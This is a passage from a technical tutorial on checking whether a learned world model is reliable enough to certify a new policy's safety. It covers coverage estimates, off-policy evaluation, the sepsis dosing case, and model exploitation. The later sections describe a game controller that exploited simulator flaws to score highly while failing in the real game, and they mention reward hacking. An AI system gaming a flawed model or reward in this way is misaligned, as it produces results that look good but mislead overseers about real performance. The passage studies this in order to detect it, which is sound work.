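The estimate is least reliable for the states that matter most, which are those the new policy reaches but the data rarely covers. If the classifier outputs 0.9999 instead of 0.999, the ratio rises from about 1,000 to about 10,000, although the classifier's accuracy hardly changes. Where the two sets do not overlap, the true ratio is infinite, and the estimate depends mainly on how long the classifier was trained and how strongly the developer penalized extreme outputs.

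Averaging the estimated ratio over held-out logs gives a simple check. If the logs cover everything the new policy does, the true ratio averages 1 over the logged pairs, because weighting each pair by its ratio recovers the new policy's occupancy. An average well below 1 suggests that the new policy visits some pairs the logs don't cover, although it may also mean that the classifier has underestimated large ratios.

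If the classifier can't tell the sets apart, they may be similar, the classifier may be too weak, or the recorded variables may not include the difference. And because the new policy's pairs usually come from the world model, the classifier may be comparing the logs with a mistaken simulation. The verifier also needs counts, because the ratio doesn't show how large the log is. At a ratio of 1,000, a log of 10,000 trips contains ten fast trips, while a log of ten million contains 10,000.

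### Novelty detection

A novelty detector learns what logged data look like and needs no examples from the new policy. A common design is the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The developer trains it only on the logs and uses its reconstruction error as the novelty score, expecting the error to be higher on unfamiliar inputs.

In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) trained an autoencoder on the logged images used to train a world model. Their planner simulates many action sequences and adds a penalty for each predicted state that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. They tested it on three simulated robot tasks with deliberately small training sets, and measured how far the final arrangement of particles was from the goal.

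| Task | Distance to goal without novelty penalty | With penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push small particles | 0.391 | 0.362 | 7% |
| Push a rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 27% |
| Move a cloth | 9.228 | 5.372 | 42% |

Each figure is an average over only five scenes, and the figures with the penalty are for the best of four weights on each task. With the smallest weight, the result for particles was worse than with no penalty (0.422). The experiment shows that avoiding novel states can improve planning, but Jing and Boularias did not measure how closely the novelty score follows the model's error.

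Their autoencoder also checks only the predicted state. Seo and colleagues compared scoring the state alone with scoring the state and action together, using density estimators, which score how common an input is in the training data. They had 1,000 safe training runs of a simulated car, none of which entered the danger zone, and they built a safety monitor on each estimator. The monitor that scored only latent states detected 56% of unsafe states, while the one that also included the action detected 87%.

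A detector can also miss the variable that decides safety. In an image of 64 × 64 pixels, a person at the far end of an aisle might fill 20 of the 4,096 pixels, so failing to reconstruct the person would barely raise the total error. Compressing the image into latent features does not necessarily solve this. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested three models of a simulated running robot. Each model's predicted overall change in features after an action closely matched the direction of the real change, but its predictions of the action's effect on the robot's speed were worse than predicting no effect. A general score over all features would have missed this failure, so a verifier should also test the variables in the safety specification separately.

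### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models, often about five, that a developer trains for the same task from different random starting points. The idea is that ample data will force the members to agree and that their predictions will diverge where data are thin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual formula. If member m predicts the next state f_m(s, a), and f̄(s, a) is the average prediction of all M members, their disagreement is

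u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖², summed over all members.

When each ensemble member predicts a probability distribution, some of the spread in the combined prediction reflects randomness in the world. Seo and colleagues remove this part by subtracting the average spread of the individual predictions from the spread of the combined one. The difference is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

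However, models can agree and still be wrong. Suppose five models each predict collisions at the frequency observed in the cart's log. The log contains no collisions, so all five predict a collision rate of zero in the fast aisle, which is five percentage points below the true rate. Fitting each model to a different random resample of the log would not make them disagree, because every resample would also contain no collisions.

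Recent tests on neural networks show that disagreement often ranks errors roughly correctly but gives the wrong size for them. Singh tested an ensemble that other researchers had released for a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). But only 4.6% of errors were no larger than the disagreement, compared with the roughly 68% expected if disagreement were an accurate standard deviation. At a single step, the share was 16%.

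Part of the shortfall came from the ensemble's design. The five members shared 89% of their parameters. After each step, the program also gave all of them the same average prediction to continue from, so their differences could not build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the 4.6% rose to 33%. Multiplying the disagreement by a constant doesn't fix the problem, because the factor needed grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. These results cover one robot with one gait, and the released files do not record which data the model was trained on.

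Even the ranking can fail away from the training data. Vakalis measured how well disagreement among five independently trained models of the running robot tracked their prediction error. The rank correlation was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. This is a serious weakness here, because a verifier needs the signal most when the new policy acts unlike the old one.

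Vakalis also combined disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data, weighting the two equally. This slightly improved the ranking for the original five models. But the same combination reduced the correlation for two other types of model, from 0.78 to 0.76 and from 0.42 to 0.39. A combination that works for one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

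Disagreement can help a verifier decide where to look first, but it can't supply the error limit ε that the bound requires. (Some methods subtract it from a policy's score as a penalty, which belongs to the discussion of pessimism.)

### Setting the threshold

All of these scores except counts need a threshold above which the verifier treats a pair as unfamiliar. *Conformal prediction* sets one from held-out logs. The verifier gives each of N held-out runs a single score, such as its highest disagreement. To limit false alarms to a share α of familiar runs, it sets the threshold at the score in position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 runs and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest score. A new run from the same distribution as the held-out runs then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold, whatever the score measures.

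Seo and colleagues used a version that ignores a small share of the highest values in each run. For the simulated car, the resulting monitor detected 95% of unsafe states and accepted 93% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it detected only 43% of unsafe states. Calibration worked well there, but the task was favorable because the danger zone was exactly the area missing from the data.

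The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar runs but doesn't ensure that the detector catches unfamiliar ones. If the score were a random number, the method would still meet the guarantee, because about 5% of familiar runs would trigger an alarm, but it would miss about 95% of unfamiliar runs. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies only to familiar data, and that predictions can be wrong even there.

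The verifier can hold out a whole region of the logs to estimate the detection rate, as well as to test extrapolation. To estimate the rate, the verifier refits the model and the detector without that region and counts how many of the runs through it trigger an alarm. The estimate applies to that kind of gap, and the new policy may reach a different kind.

False alarms also limit how small a gap the verifier can measure. If the verifier treats every flagged run as a possible failure, a 5% false-alarm rate can add five percentage points to the harm bound. Reducing this to 0.1 points requires at least 999 held-out runs, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

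### Drawing the coverage map

This step produces a map that divides state-action pairs into covered, thinly covered and uncovered regions and gives the share of the new policy's visits in each. The table shows an invented example for the warehouse with 50 aisles, where each trip counts as one step and the log contains no collisions. The error limits hold for all aisles simultaneously with 95% confidence. The last column is each limit multiplied by the share of trips and by a horizon of 20 trips.

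| Region | Logged trips per aisle | Limit on error in collision rate | Share of new policy's trips | Addition to harm bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | At least 14,000 | 0.05% | 97% | 0.97 points |
| Thinly covered | 700 to 14,000 | 1% | 2.9% | 0.58 points |
| Uncovered | Fewer than 700 | 100% | 0.1% | 2.0 points |

The three parts add up to about 3.6 percentage points, and more than half of that comes from one trip in a thousand. The shares can come from simulation, because the bound also holds for the policy's occupancy in the model if the error limits are correct. Those limits depend on the records being independent and free of hidden confounding.

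For a model that works from images, the verifier can sort pairs into the same three regions by their detector scores, but no detector provides the error limits for those regions. Flagged pairs belong in the uncovered region, with an assumed error of 100%. The verifier needs evidence from real outcomes before assigning a smaller error to unflagged pairs.

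## Reweighting logged data to test the model for the new policy

If the logs contain actions the new policy would choose, a verifier can test the world model against real outcomes without running that policy. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data from one policy to estimate how another would perform. The verifier gives more weight to logged behavior that the new policy would repeat often, calculates the weighted rate of harm, and compares it with the model's prediction. A clear difference is evidence against the model, but agreement is much weaker evidence for it, especially when a few records carry most of the weight.

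### Weighting whole trajectories

A *trajectory* is one logged run from start to finish. *Importance sampling* multiplies its outcome by the probability of the run under the new policy divided by its probability under the behavior policy. The starting state and the transitions are equally likely under both policies, so they cancel, and only the choices of action remain:

ρ = [π_new(a₀ | s₀) / π_log(a₀ | s₀)] × [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_log(a₁ | s₁)] × …

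estimated harm = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ yᵢ, summed over n trajectories, where yᵢ is 1 if run i ended in harm and 0 otherwise.

The formula doesn't use a world model, so its result can test one. But the verifier needs the behavior policy's probabilities. If people made the decisions, someone has to estimate them, and the errors multiply across steps. An error of 10% in the same direction at each of 20 steps changes the weight by a factor of 6.7.

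In the original warehouse log, each trip is a trajectory with a single decision. The new policy never takes the slow aisle, so the 9,990 slow-aisle trips have a weight of zero. The ten fast trips each have a weight of 1,000, equal to the coverage coefficient. None of those ten ended in a collision, so the estimate is zero, as the model predicts.

The *effective sample size* shows how little this agreement is worth. It is approximately the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

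effective sample size = (Σρᵢ)² / Σρᵢ²

For the cart, this is 10,000² / (10 × 1,000²) = 10. Ten trips without a collision give the same 95% upper limit on the collision rate as before, 25.9%. At that rate, a cart making 20 fast trips would have a 99.75% chance of at least one collision. The log is therefore consistent with both the model's prediction of zero collisions and a near-certain collision over those 20 trips.

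Standard error bars would hide this. Every weighted outcome is zero, so the standard error is also zero, and resampling the log always gives zero. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a strict alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the weighted outcomes. Here the range is 1,000, and the resulting limit on the collision probability is about 13.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that people use normal approximations instead. When harms are rare and weights are large, the normal approximation is more dangerous than the strict interval.

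The number of logged trajectories that match the new policy falls quickly as runs get longer. Suppose the new policy always makes one particular choice at each decision, and the behavior policy makes the same choice half the time. The table shows how many of 10,000 trajectories match the new policy at every decision so far.

| Decisions | Share that match throughout | Matching trajectories | 95% upper limit on harm if none was harmed |
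|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | about 310 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | most likely none | 100% |

The first three rows use a refinement that Jiang and Li call step-wise importance sampling. It weights each event only by the decisions made up to that point, so a trajectory that departs from the new policy at step 6 still counts as evidence about the first five steps. A log may therefore support a claim about five steps but provide no useful evidence about 20.

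A common way to limit the effect of large weights is to divide by their sum instead of by n. This *weighted* importance sampling always gives a harm rate between 0 and 1 and usually varies less from one log to the next, but it is biased in small samples. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) point out in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that with a single trajectory the normalized weight is always 1, so the method estimates the behavior policy's performance. The estimate approaches the new policy's performance only as trajectories accumulate. If the behavior policy was careful and the new one isn't, a small log will make the new policy look too safe.

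### Weighting single steps

Trajectory weights treat two runs as different even when they pass through the same states. The alternative is to weight each logged step by the density ratio w(s, a) = d_new(s, a) / d_log(s, a), the quantity that a classifier can estimate. In this setting people call it a *marginalized* ratio. For runs of H steps,

probability of harm = H × (average over logged steps of w(s, a) · y),

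where y is 1 if harm first occurs at that step and 0 otherwise.

The gain can be large. In the 20-decision example, trajectory weights gave no upper limit on the probability of harm. But if every decision in that example starts from the same situation, whatever happened earlier, the 10,000 trajectories contain 200,000 comparable steps. Half of these steps match the new policy, and each match has a weight of 2. If the steps are independent and none ended in harm, the 95% upper limit is about 0.003% per step, or 0.06% over 20 steps.

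This improvement depends on the recorded state being complete. Unrecorded brake wear, for example, makes the twentieth step riskier than the first, and pooling the steps hides this. Trajectory weights would still be valid because they compare whole sequences of actions, provided that the behavior policy's choices did not depend on the wear. So the verifier gains precision by assuming that the recorded state is complete, which the logs may not be able to confirm. Hidden confounding can also bias estimates made with either kind of weight.

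The ratio itself has to be estimated, and no record in the log shows its true value. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, use a balance condition to compare candidate ratios. With a discount factor γ, the correct ratio must satisfy

average over logs of w(s, a) · [f(s, a) − γ f(s′, π)] = (1 − γ) × (average of f at the start)

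for every bounded function f, where f(s′, π) is the average of f over the new policy's actions in the next state. Setting f to 1 everywhere gives the earlier check that the ratios average 1 over the logs. Other choices of f can expose errors that leave this average unchanged. To decide which functions to try, they take the logarithm of one candidate ratio divided by another, for each pair of candidates. Their method needs no extra fitted model, but it presupposes that the logs cover the new policy.

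### Using the model as a baseline

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the world model's prediction and corrects it with logged outcomes. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences, and Thomas and Brunskill derived a form that is easier to interpret. As before, ĥ(s, k) is the model's probability of harm from state s with k steps to go. Let q̂(s, a, k) be the average of ĥ(s′, k) over the next states that the model predicts after action a. Then

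estimated harm = (average of ĥ(s₀, H) over logged starting states) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ ρᵢₜ · [ĥ(sₜ₊₁, k) − q̂(sₜ, aₜ, k)],

where k = H − t − 1 and ρᵢₜ is the weight of run i for its decisions up to and including step t.

The first term is the model's prediction. Each bracket compares the risk at the state that actually came next with the model's average risk for that step. For a given state and action, the bracket averages to e(s, a), the weighted one-step error in the simulation identity. The whole correction therefore estimates the quantity the verifier wants, which is the gap between the true and predicted probability of harm under the new policy.

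Suppose a better warehouse log has 10,000 trips, including 1,000 fast trips, 50 of which had a collision, and the model predicts a collision rate of 2% in the fast aisle. Each fast trip has a weight of 10. The 50 trips with a collision contribute 50 × 10 × 0.98, or 490, and the other 950 contribute 950 × 10 × (−0.02), or −190. Dividing the total of 300 by 10,000 gives a correction of three percentage points, so the estimate is 5%. The standard error is about 0.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 4.4 points for the model's error. Zero is well outside that interval, so the log refutes the model. The verifier could also keep the model and add 4.4 points, the top of the interval, to its prediction for a single trip.

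In the original log, the model predicts no collision and none of the ten fast trips had one, so the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate equals the model's prediction.

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is accurate if the model is accurate, even when the weights are somewhat wrong, and unbiased if the weights are right, even when the model is poor. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) extends this property to density ratios. Double robustness doesn't help with actions missing from the logs, because there are no logged outcomes for them to correct the model.

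Jiang and Li also require that neither the model nor the new policy depend on the trajectories used in the correction. A developer who optimized a policy in a model fitted to the ten lucky trips can't use those trips for the correction. If the policy was developed without the log, the developer can split the log into parts, fit the model to all but one part, apply the correction to the part left out, repeat this for each part, and average the results. If the policy was optimized on the whole log, the correction needs new data.

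Jiang and Li tested estimators on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car has to climb out of a valley, using logs of 5,000 runs of random actions with a horizon of 100 steps. They evaluated four policies that resembled the random one to different degrees. With a suitable split of the data, the doubly robust estimator had a lower error than both plain and weighted importance sampling for all four. On a second task, sailing across a grid in changing wind, weighted importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four policies. Jiang and Li also propose a variant with less variance, but it assumes the model's transition probabilities are correct, so a verifier can't use it to test them.

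Even a good baseline can reduce variance only so far. Jiang and Li prove a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator when different histories never lead to the same state. The bound remains even with a perfect model, because the real environment is random. In the 20-decision example, suppose harm occurs only at the last step, with a probability of 5%. Estimating this probability with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 500 million logged trajectories, compared with about 475 real runs of the new policy.

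Thomas and Brunskill built two small test problems to show when the model's prediction is better than a reweighted estimate and when it is worse. In one, the model's form was too simple for the environment, so its error stopped falling as they added data, while the weighted doubly robust estimate's error kept falling. In the other, the model quickly became correct, and its prediction beat the reweighted estimate. They therefore proposed MAGIC, an estimator that blends the model's prediction with the reweighted estimate. It estimates the model's bias by the distance between the model's prediction and a confidence interval around the reweighted estimate. In their simulations, MAGIC generally did about as well as the better of the two methods it combines.

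This blend is poorly suited to a safety test because it tends to give the model more weight when the log is small. The confidence interval is then wide and will often contain the model's prediction, in which case the estimated bias is zero. Thomas and Brunskill chose this deliberately, because they wanted the lowest average error and variance is usually the larger problem in small samples. A verifier who must guard against an overoptimistic model should report the interval itself and use its unfavorable end.

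### Scoring a model for many policies at once

The correction above applies to one policy at a time. A developer who is still changing the policy would like a model that holds up for a whole range of them. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, designed a training loss for this purpose. Developers usually fit a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that makes the logged outcomes most probable, and rare actions then have little influence on the result. The minimax loss is

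L(w, V, T̂) = average over logs of w(s, a) · [(model's average of V at the next state) − V(s′)],

where w is a possible density ratio and V is a possible value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state. The developer lists the ratios and value functions that might matter, finds the pair that makes the size of L largest, and chooses the model for which this worst case is smallest. For the true transition probabilities L is zero whatever the pair, so a loss clearly different from zero reveals an error.

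In the log with 9,000 slow trips and 1,000 fast ones, 50 of the fast trips ended in a collision. Suppose the model can only give one collision rate for both aisles. Maximum likelihood gives 0.5%, the overall average. If the list contains only the weights for an all-fast policy, the minimax loss gives 5%, which is right for that policy. If the list also contains the weights for an all-slow policy, the minimax loss gives 2.5%, which is wrong by the same amount for both. Voloshin and colleagues describe this trade-off in general terms, explaining that making a model robust to more policies makes it less accurate for each one.

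A model that can give each aisle its own rate doesn't have to trade accuracy in one aisle for accuracy in another. For tables of this kind, where every state-action pair appears in the log, they prove that the minimax loss and maximum likelihood yield the same model, namely the observed frequencies. So the method would not have helped with the original log. It can make a limited model fit the new policy's behavior more closely, but it can't supply outcomes that were never recorded.

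They guarantee that, with unlimited data, the error in a policy's value is at most γ times the worst-case loss. This requires that, for every candidate model, the lists contain either the policy's density ratio in the real environment and its value function in the model, or its density ratio in the model and its value function in the real environment. Developers can check the parts that concern the model by simulation before looking at the data, but they have to assume the parts that concern the real environment.

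In a pole-balancing task with a modified reward, the minimax loss gave an evaluation error almost ten times smaller than maximum likelihood did. A second experiment used a one-dimensional system with random disturbances and allowed only deterministic models. As the set of candidates grew, minimizing the loss no longer selected the model with the correct coefficients, but one whose wrong coefficients compensated for the missing randomness. This model gave a better estimate of the policy's value, but optimizing a new policy in it would give a worse result than using the correct coefficients. A model that passes this test is therefore suitable for evaluating the listed policies but may be unsuitable for planning.

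### Choosing among several models

Developers often have to choose among several candidate simulators for the new policy. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the obvious method is biased when the environment is random. That method simulates each logged step and chooses the model with the smallest average distance between the simulated and real next states. If the true collision rate is 5%, a correct simulator will fail to match the real outcome on 9.5% of trips, because its random collisions rarely fall on the same trips as the real ones. A simulator that never produces a collision will fail to match on only 5%, so the method selects the unsafe model.

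Likelihood avoids this bias, but many complex simulators produce samples without giving their probabilities. Liu and colleagues instead compare the value functions that the simulators imply. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the expected future reward under the new policy after action a in state s, according to simulator i. For the correct function, the difference

Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γ Qᵢ(s′, π)

averages zero at every state-action pair, where r is the logged reward. Squaring the difference before averaging would bring back the bias, because randomness in the next state adds to the score by an amount that varies from one candidate to another. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, multiplies the difference by each candidate function Qₖ in turn, averages over the logs, and gives simulator i the worst of these results as its score. The simulator with the lowest score wins. Halving the guaranteed error takes about four times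 as much data, compared with 16 times for the best earlier method of this kind.

They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Fifteen simulators differed in gravity and another 15 in the amount of noise. Some of these also served as the real environment and produced logs of 3,200 steps. For each logged step, the researchers estimated the value functions from 128 simulated runs. Their method was reliable across the settings, whereas other methods sometimes did better but failed badly when the real environment changed. The distance score did poorly with high noise, as expected from the theory. The researchers were surprised that three more elaborate selectors, which also used each simulator's one-step predictions, were generally less accurate than the tournament.

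Two of their other results matter more to a verifier. When they mixed data from the new policy with data from a very different one, most selectors got worse as the share from the new policy shrank. When the true environment was missing from the list, errors rose by similar amounts for all methods. Because a tournament always produces a winner, winning is no evidence that the model is good enough.

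Van der Laan and colleagues found a related weakness in the version of the tournament that Liu and colleagues used in their main experiments. That version divides each result by the spread, in the logs, of the function Qₖ or of a difference between two such functions. If that function varies mainly in rare states missing from the logs, its measured spread is too small, and the method can choose a clearly wrong candidate even when an almost perfect one is on the list. Van der Laan and colleagues' replacement uses the differences between pairs of candidates without rescaling them and subtracts a penalty for large differences. It was often more accurate on Hopper and roughly as accurate on a second benchmark.

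### A treatment policy for sepsis

The best-known applied case is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski and colleagues (2018) learned a dosing policy from about 17,000 hospital admissions. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations, with one decision every four hours. They then built a small world model by counting the transitions between states, and computed the best policy in that model.

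They repeated this to produce 500 candidates and used weighted importance sampling on held-out patients to choose one whose lower confidence limit was high. They then evaluated it on about 79,000 admissions from a second database. The policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones.

The second database was an important safeguard, because choosing the best of 500 candidates on the same held-out patients favors lucky scores. It did not solve the problem of matching, though. The records covered up to 72 hours per patient, or 18 decisions. If doctors had agreed with the policy on 80% of decisions, independently each time, about 1,400 of the 79,000 patients would have matched throughout. With 50% agreement, the expected number is less than one. (These rates of agreement are illustrative.)

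In *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, which uses sepsis as an example, Gottesman and colleagues (2019) warned that the effective sample size depends on how many patient histories agree with the proposed policy and shrinks as the number of decisions grows. They also asked whether the algorithm had access to everything that influenced the doctors. A doctor may give a higher dose because a patient looks worse than the recorded measurements indicate. This would make high doses appear more harmful than they are and could also explain part of the link between matching doses and survival.

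Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the treatment that the policy recommended for individual patients and questioned whether it was optimal. Komorowski and colleagues responded to published reviews of their work by describing the method in more detail. In a later safety study, Festor and colleagues (2022) defined four dangerous treatment decisions with clinical experts' help. In three of the four scenarios, the policy recommended fewer dangerous decisions than the doctors had made, and there was no significant difference in the fourth. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage such decisions and trained a safer version. Checking for dangerous decisions needs no importance weights, because it inspects the recommendations directly. But it covers only hazards that experts can specify in advance, and it doesn't estimate how many patients would survive.

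### When the logs cannot answer

The effective sample size a verifier needs depends on the claim. If no harm has occurred, the earlier 3/n rule applies with the effective sample size as n, so a limit of 0.1% requires an effective sample size of about 3,000. The rule is accurate enough when the useful records have equal weights, but otherwise it is only a rough guide. If the log's effective sample size is too small, the verifier can shorten the horizon until the sample size is large enough, as in the table above, or stop.

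A large effective sample size is not enough, because the log can still miss much of the new policy's behavior. Suppose the new policy takes the fast aisle on half its trips, and the behavior policy did so only once in 100,000. A log of 10,000 trips will probably contain no fast trips. Every slow trip then has a weight of about 0.5, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 10,000, although half of the new policy's behavior is missing. The average weight shows the problem because it is about 0.5 instead of 1, and an average far from 1 is a reason to stop.

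The verifier should also remove the few trajectories with the largest weights and repeat the calculation. If the conclusion changes, it depends on those trajectories, and the stated confidence interval is probably too narrow.

Disagreement between estimators is harder to interpret. If the model's prediction lies outside the interval of a doubly robust estimate with a large effective sample size, the model has probably failed for this policy. When the weights are poor, the estimate from the logs may be wrong instead. In two simulated movement tasks, Ariq and Ahmad compared ways of picking the best of several policies without any real trials. Fitted Q-evaluation, which learns a value function from logs by repeated regression, had normalized losses of 0.189 and 0.131 from picking the wrong policy, while running the policies in the world model gave losses of 0.0004 and 0.069. Picking whichever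 estimate looks safest doesn't resolve the disagreement either. If the verifier can't trace it to a specific fault, the verifier can settle the question only by correcting the model's predictions with outcomes from fresh real trials of the new policy.

Agreement can be just as uninformative when data are scarce. The doubly robust estimate then stays close to the model's prediction, and weighted importance sampling stays close to the average return logged under the behavior policy. If the model was fitted to the same logged data, all three numbers may agree for reasons unrelated to the new policy.

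## Using an optimizer to search for the model's errors

Reweighted logs can expose a model's errors only where they contain some of the new policy's choices. To find errors elsewhere, a verifier can run an optimizer inside the learned model, try the resulting policies in the real environment, and compare the outcomes with the model's predictions. This helps find errors because the optimizer tends toward states where the model's predictions are too favorable.

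### A game agent that exploited its model

*Model exploitation* is optimization that favors behavior that scores well in the model but badly in the real environment. The best-known example is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

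Ha and Schmidhuber recorded games played by a random policy and fitted a world model to them. One network compressed each screen image into a short list of numbers, and a second predicted a probability distribution for the next list. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, using an algorithm that tried many variants of the controller and shifted toward those with the highest scores.

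A temperature setting controlled how random the model's predictions were. At low temperatures, the controller learned movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. The same movements have neither effect in the real game.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
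| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moved at random survived about 210 steps in the real game, so the two controllers with the best simulated scores had learned nothing useful. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, explains that a higher temperature helps stop the controller from exploiting the model's imperfections. A trick that depends on one exact response from the model stops working when the response varies.

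As the temperature rose, the simulated score fell steadily, while the real score rose and then fell, so nobody could have found the best temperature from the simulated scores alone. Added randomness is also a crude safeguard, because it makes the whole game harder without correcting the model's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the experiment, draws the general lesson that an agent trained in a world model optimizes against the quirks of a neural network.

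### Why some exploitation is almost unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable, for a given reward function and set of policies, if the model ranks two policies in the set in the wrong order. An optimizer that compares those two policies in the model will choose the worse one.

The paper proves that this happens whenever the set contains some policy and every policy sufficiently similar to it. The only exceptions are when the policies have exactly the same ranking in the model as in reality, or when they all have equal value in one of the two. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

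A model can rank two policies in the wrong order even when it ranks the routes they use correctly. Suppose a warehouse has two fast aisles, A and B, and a slow one. After allowing for collisions, a trip through A is worth 0.1 points more than a slow trip, and a trip through B is worth 0.2 points more. The model estimates these gains at 0.2 and 0.3. One policy takes A on 40% of trips, another takes B on 25%, and both use the slow aisle otherwise. The first policy's real gain is 0.04 points per trip and the second's is 0.05, so the second is better. The model predicts gains of 0.08 and 0.075, so it ranks the first policy higher.

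The proof generalizes this example. A small change in a policy's action probabilities changes its value in the model at one rate and its real value at another. Unless one rate is the same positive multiple of the other for every possible change, some small change raises the value in the model and lowers it in reality, so the model ranks the policies before and after that change in the wrong order. If the condition does hold at every policy in even a small region, the two rankings must agree everywhere, because each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities.

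Better optimization does not avoid the problem, because the result also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies. However, the theorem sets no minimum size for the reversals. In the example above, choosing the wrong policy loses 0.01 points per trip. Rankings also matter less to a verifier than how much harm each policy causes. A model could rank every policy correctly and still understate each one's collision rate by five percentage points.

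Developers often compare a short list of finished policies, and the theorem does not cover finite lists. Skalse and colleagues studied finite lists for reward hacking, in which optimization exploits a flawed reward function instead of a flawed model. They proved that for almost every finite list of policies, some reward function ranks them differently from the true one without reversing any pair (it may rate two policies as equal). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same conditions do not guarantee a counterpart for transition models. Its counterexample is a set of three policies that every possible transition model ranks in the same order, so no model could mislead anyone about their order. The paper leaves open which finite lists allow a model that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair.

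To separate serious reversals from negligible ones, the paper introduces a tolerance, here written Δ. A reversal counts only if the model favors one policy by more than Δ and reality favors the other by more than Δ. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's one-step error is at most ε at every state-action pair. Then no such reversal is possible as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

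H = ½ × [(1 + Δ) + √((1 − Δ)² + 4Δ/ε)].

If Δ is 1, the most a policy can earn in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√ε. A one-step error of 1% then gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% gives 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore takes a model 100 times as accurate.

No better general formula is possible, because for some pairs of models a serious reversal appears as soon as the horizon exceeds H. For most pairs of models, though, the formula is very conservative. In two small examples with an effective horizon of 10, the theory allowed reversals of up to 8.8 and 8.5 points, but the largest that occurred were 0.7 and 4.4. Like the original simulation lemma, the formula requires a limit on the model's error at every state-action pair.

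### The best-looking candidate looks too good

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) analyzes how much a search inflates the winning candidate's score. It studies *surrogates*, models that predict the results of expensive experiments so that engineers can screen many designs cheaply. A world model serves as a surrogate when a developer uses it to score policies. Over-prediction means rating a candidate better than it is, so when the model predicts the probability of harm, over-prediction means predicting a probability that is too low.

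Suppose a surrogate's error averages zero for each of N candidates and is no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Ma and Zhao prove that the surrogate then over-predicts the selected candidate's value by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average.

The argument is short. The over-prediction at the winner cannot exceed M, the largest of zero and the N errors. For any positive number t,

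exp(t × average of M) ≤ average of exp(tM) ≤ (N + 1) × exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex. The second replaces the largest term with the sum of all N + 1 terms and uses the assumption about extremes. Taking logarithms and choosing t to minimize the bound gives a slightly tighter result, σ√(2 ln(N + 1)).

With errors of two percentage points and 10,000 candidates, the simple limit is 12.1 points and the tighter one is 8.6. Ma and Zhao also prove that the effect can be nearly this large. If all the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the average over-prediction is at least 4.7 points, and direct calculation gives about 7.7. So if each of 10,000 policies had a 9% probability of causing harm, the selected policy's predicted probability would average only about 1.3%.

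The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. A million candidates raise the tighter limit from 8.6 to 10.5 points. But a verifier can't simply add this amount to the model's prediction, because σ is unknown outside the logs and the errors there may not average zero. N is also hard to count when an optimizer improves one policy step by step, because it compares many similar policies with similar errors.

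Average accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. In one of Ma and Zhao's constructions, half the candidates have a true value of 1 and the other half 0. The surrogate is right about all of them except one candidate with a true value of 0, which it rates slightly above 1. An optimizer that picks the highest-rated candidate will therefore pick that one, even though with 1,000 candidates the surrogate explains more than 99% of the variation in true values.

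### Auditing the winners

A verifier can measure the effect directly by imitating the search that produced the new policy:

1. Freeze the model, and decide in advance how large an over-prediction counts as a failure.
2. Run many independent searches in the frozen model, each with the same reward and as wide a search as the developer used.
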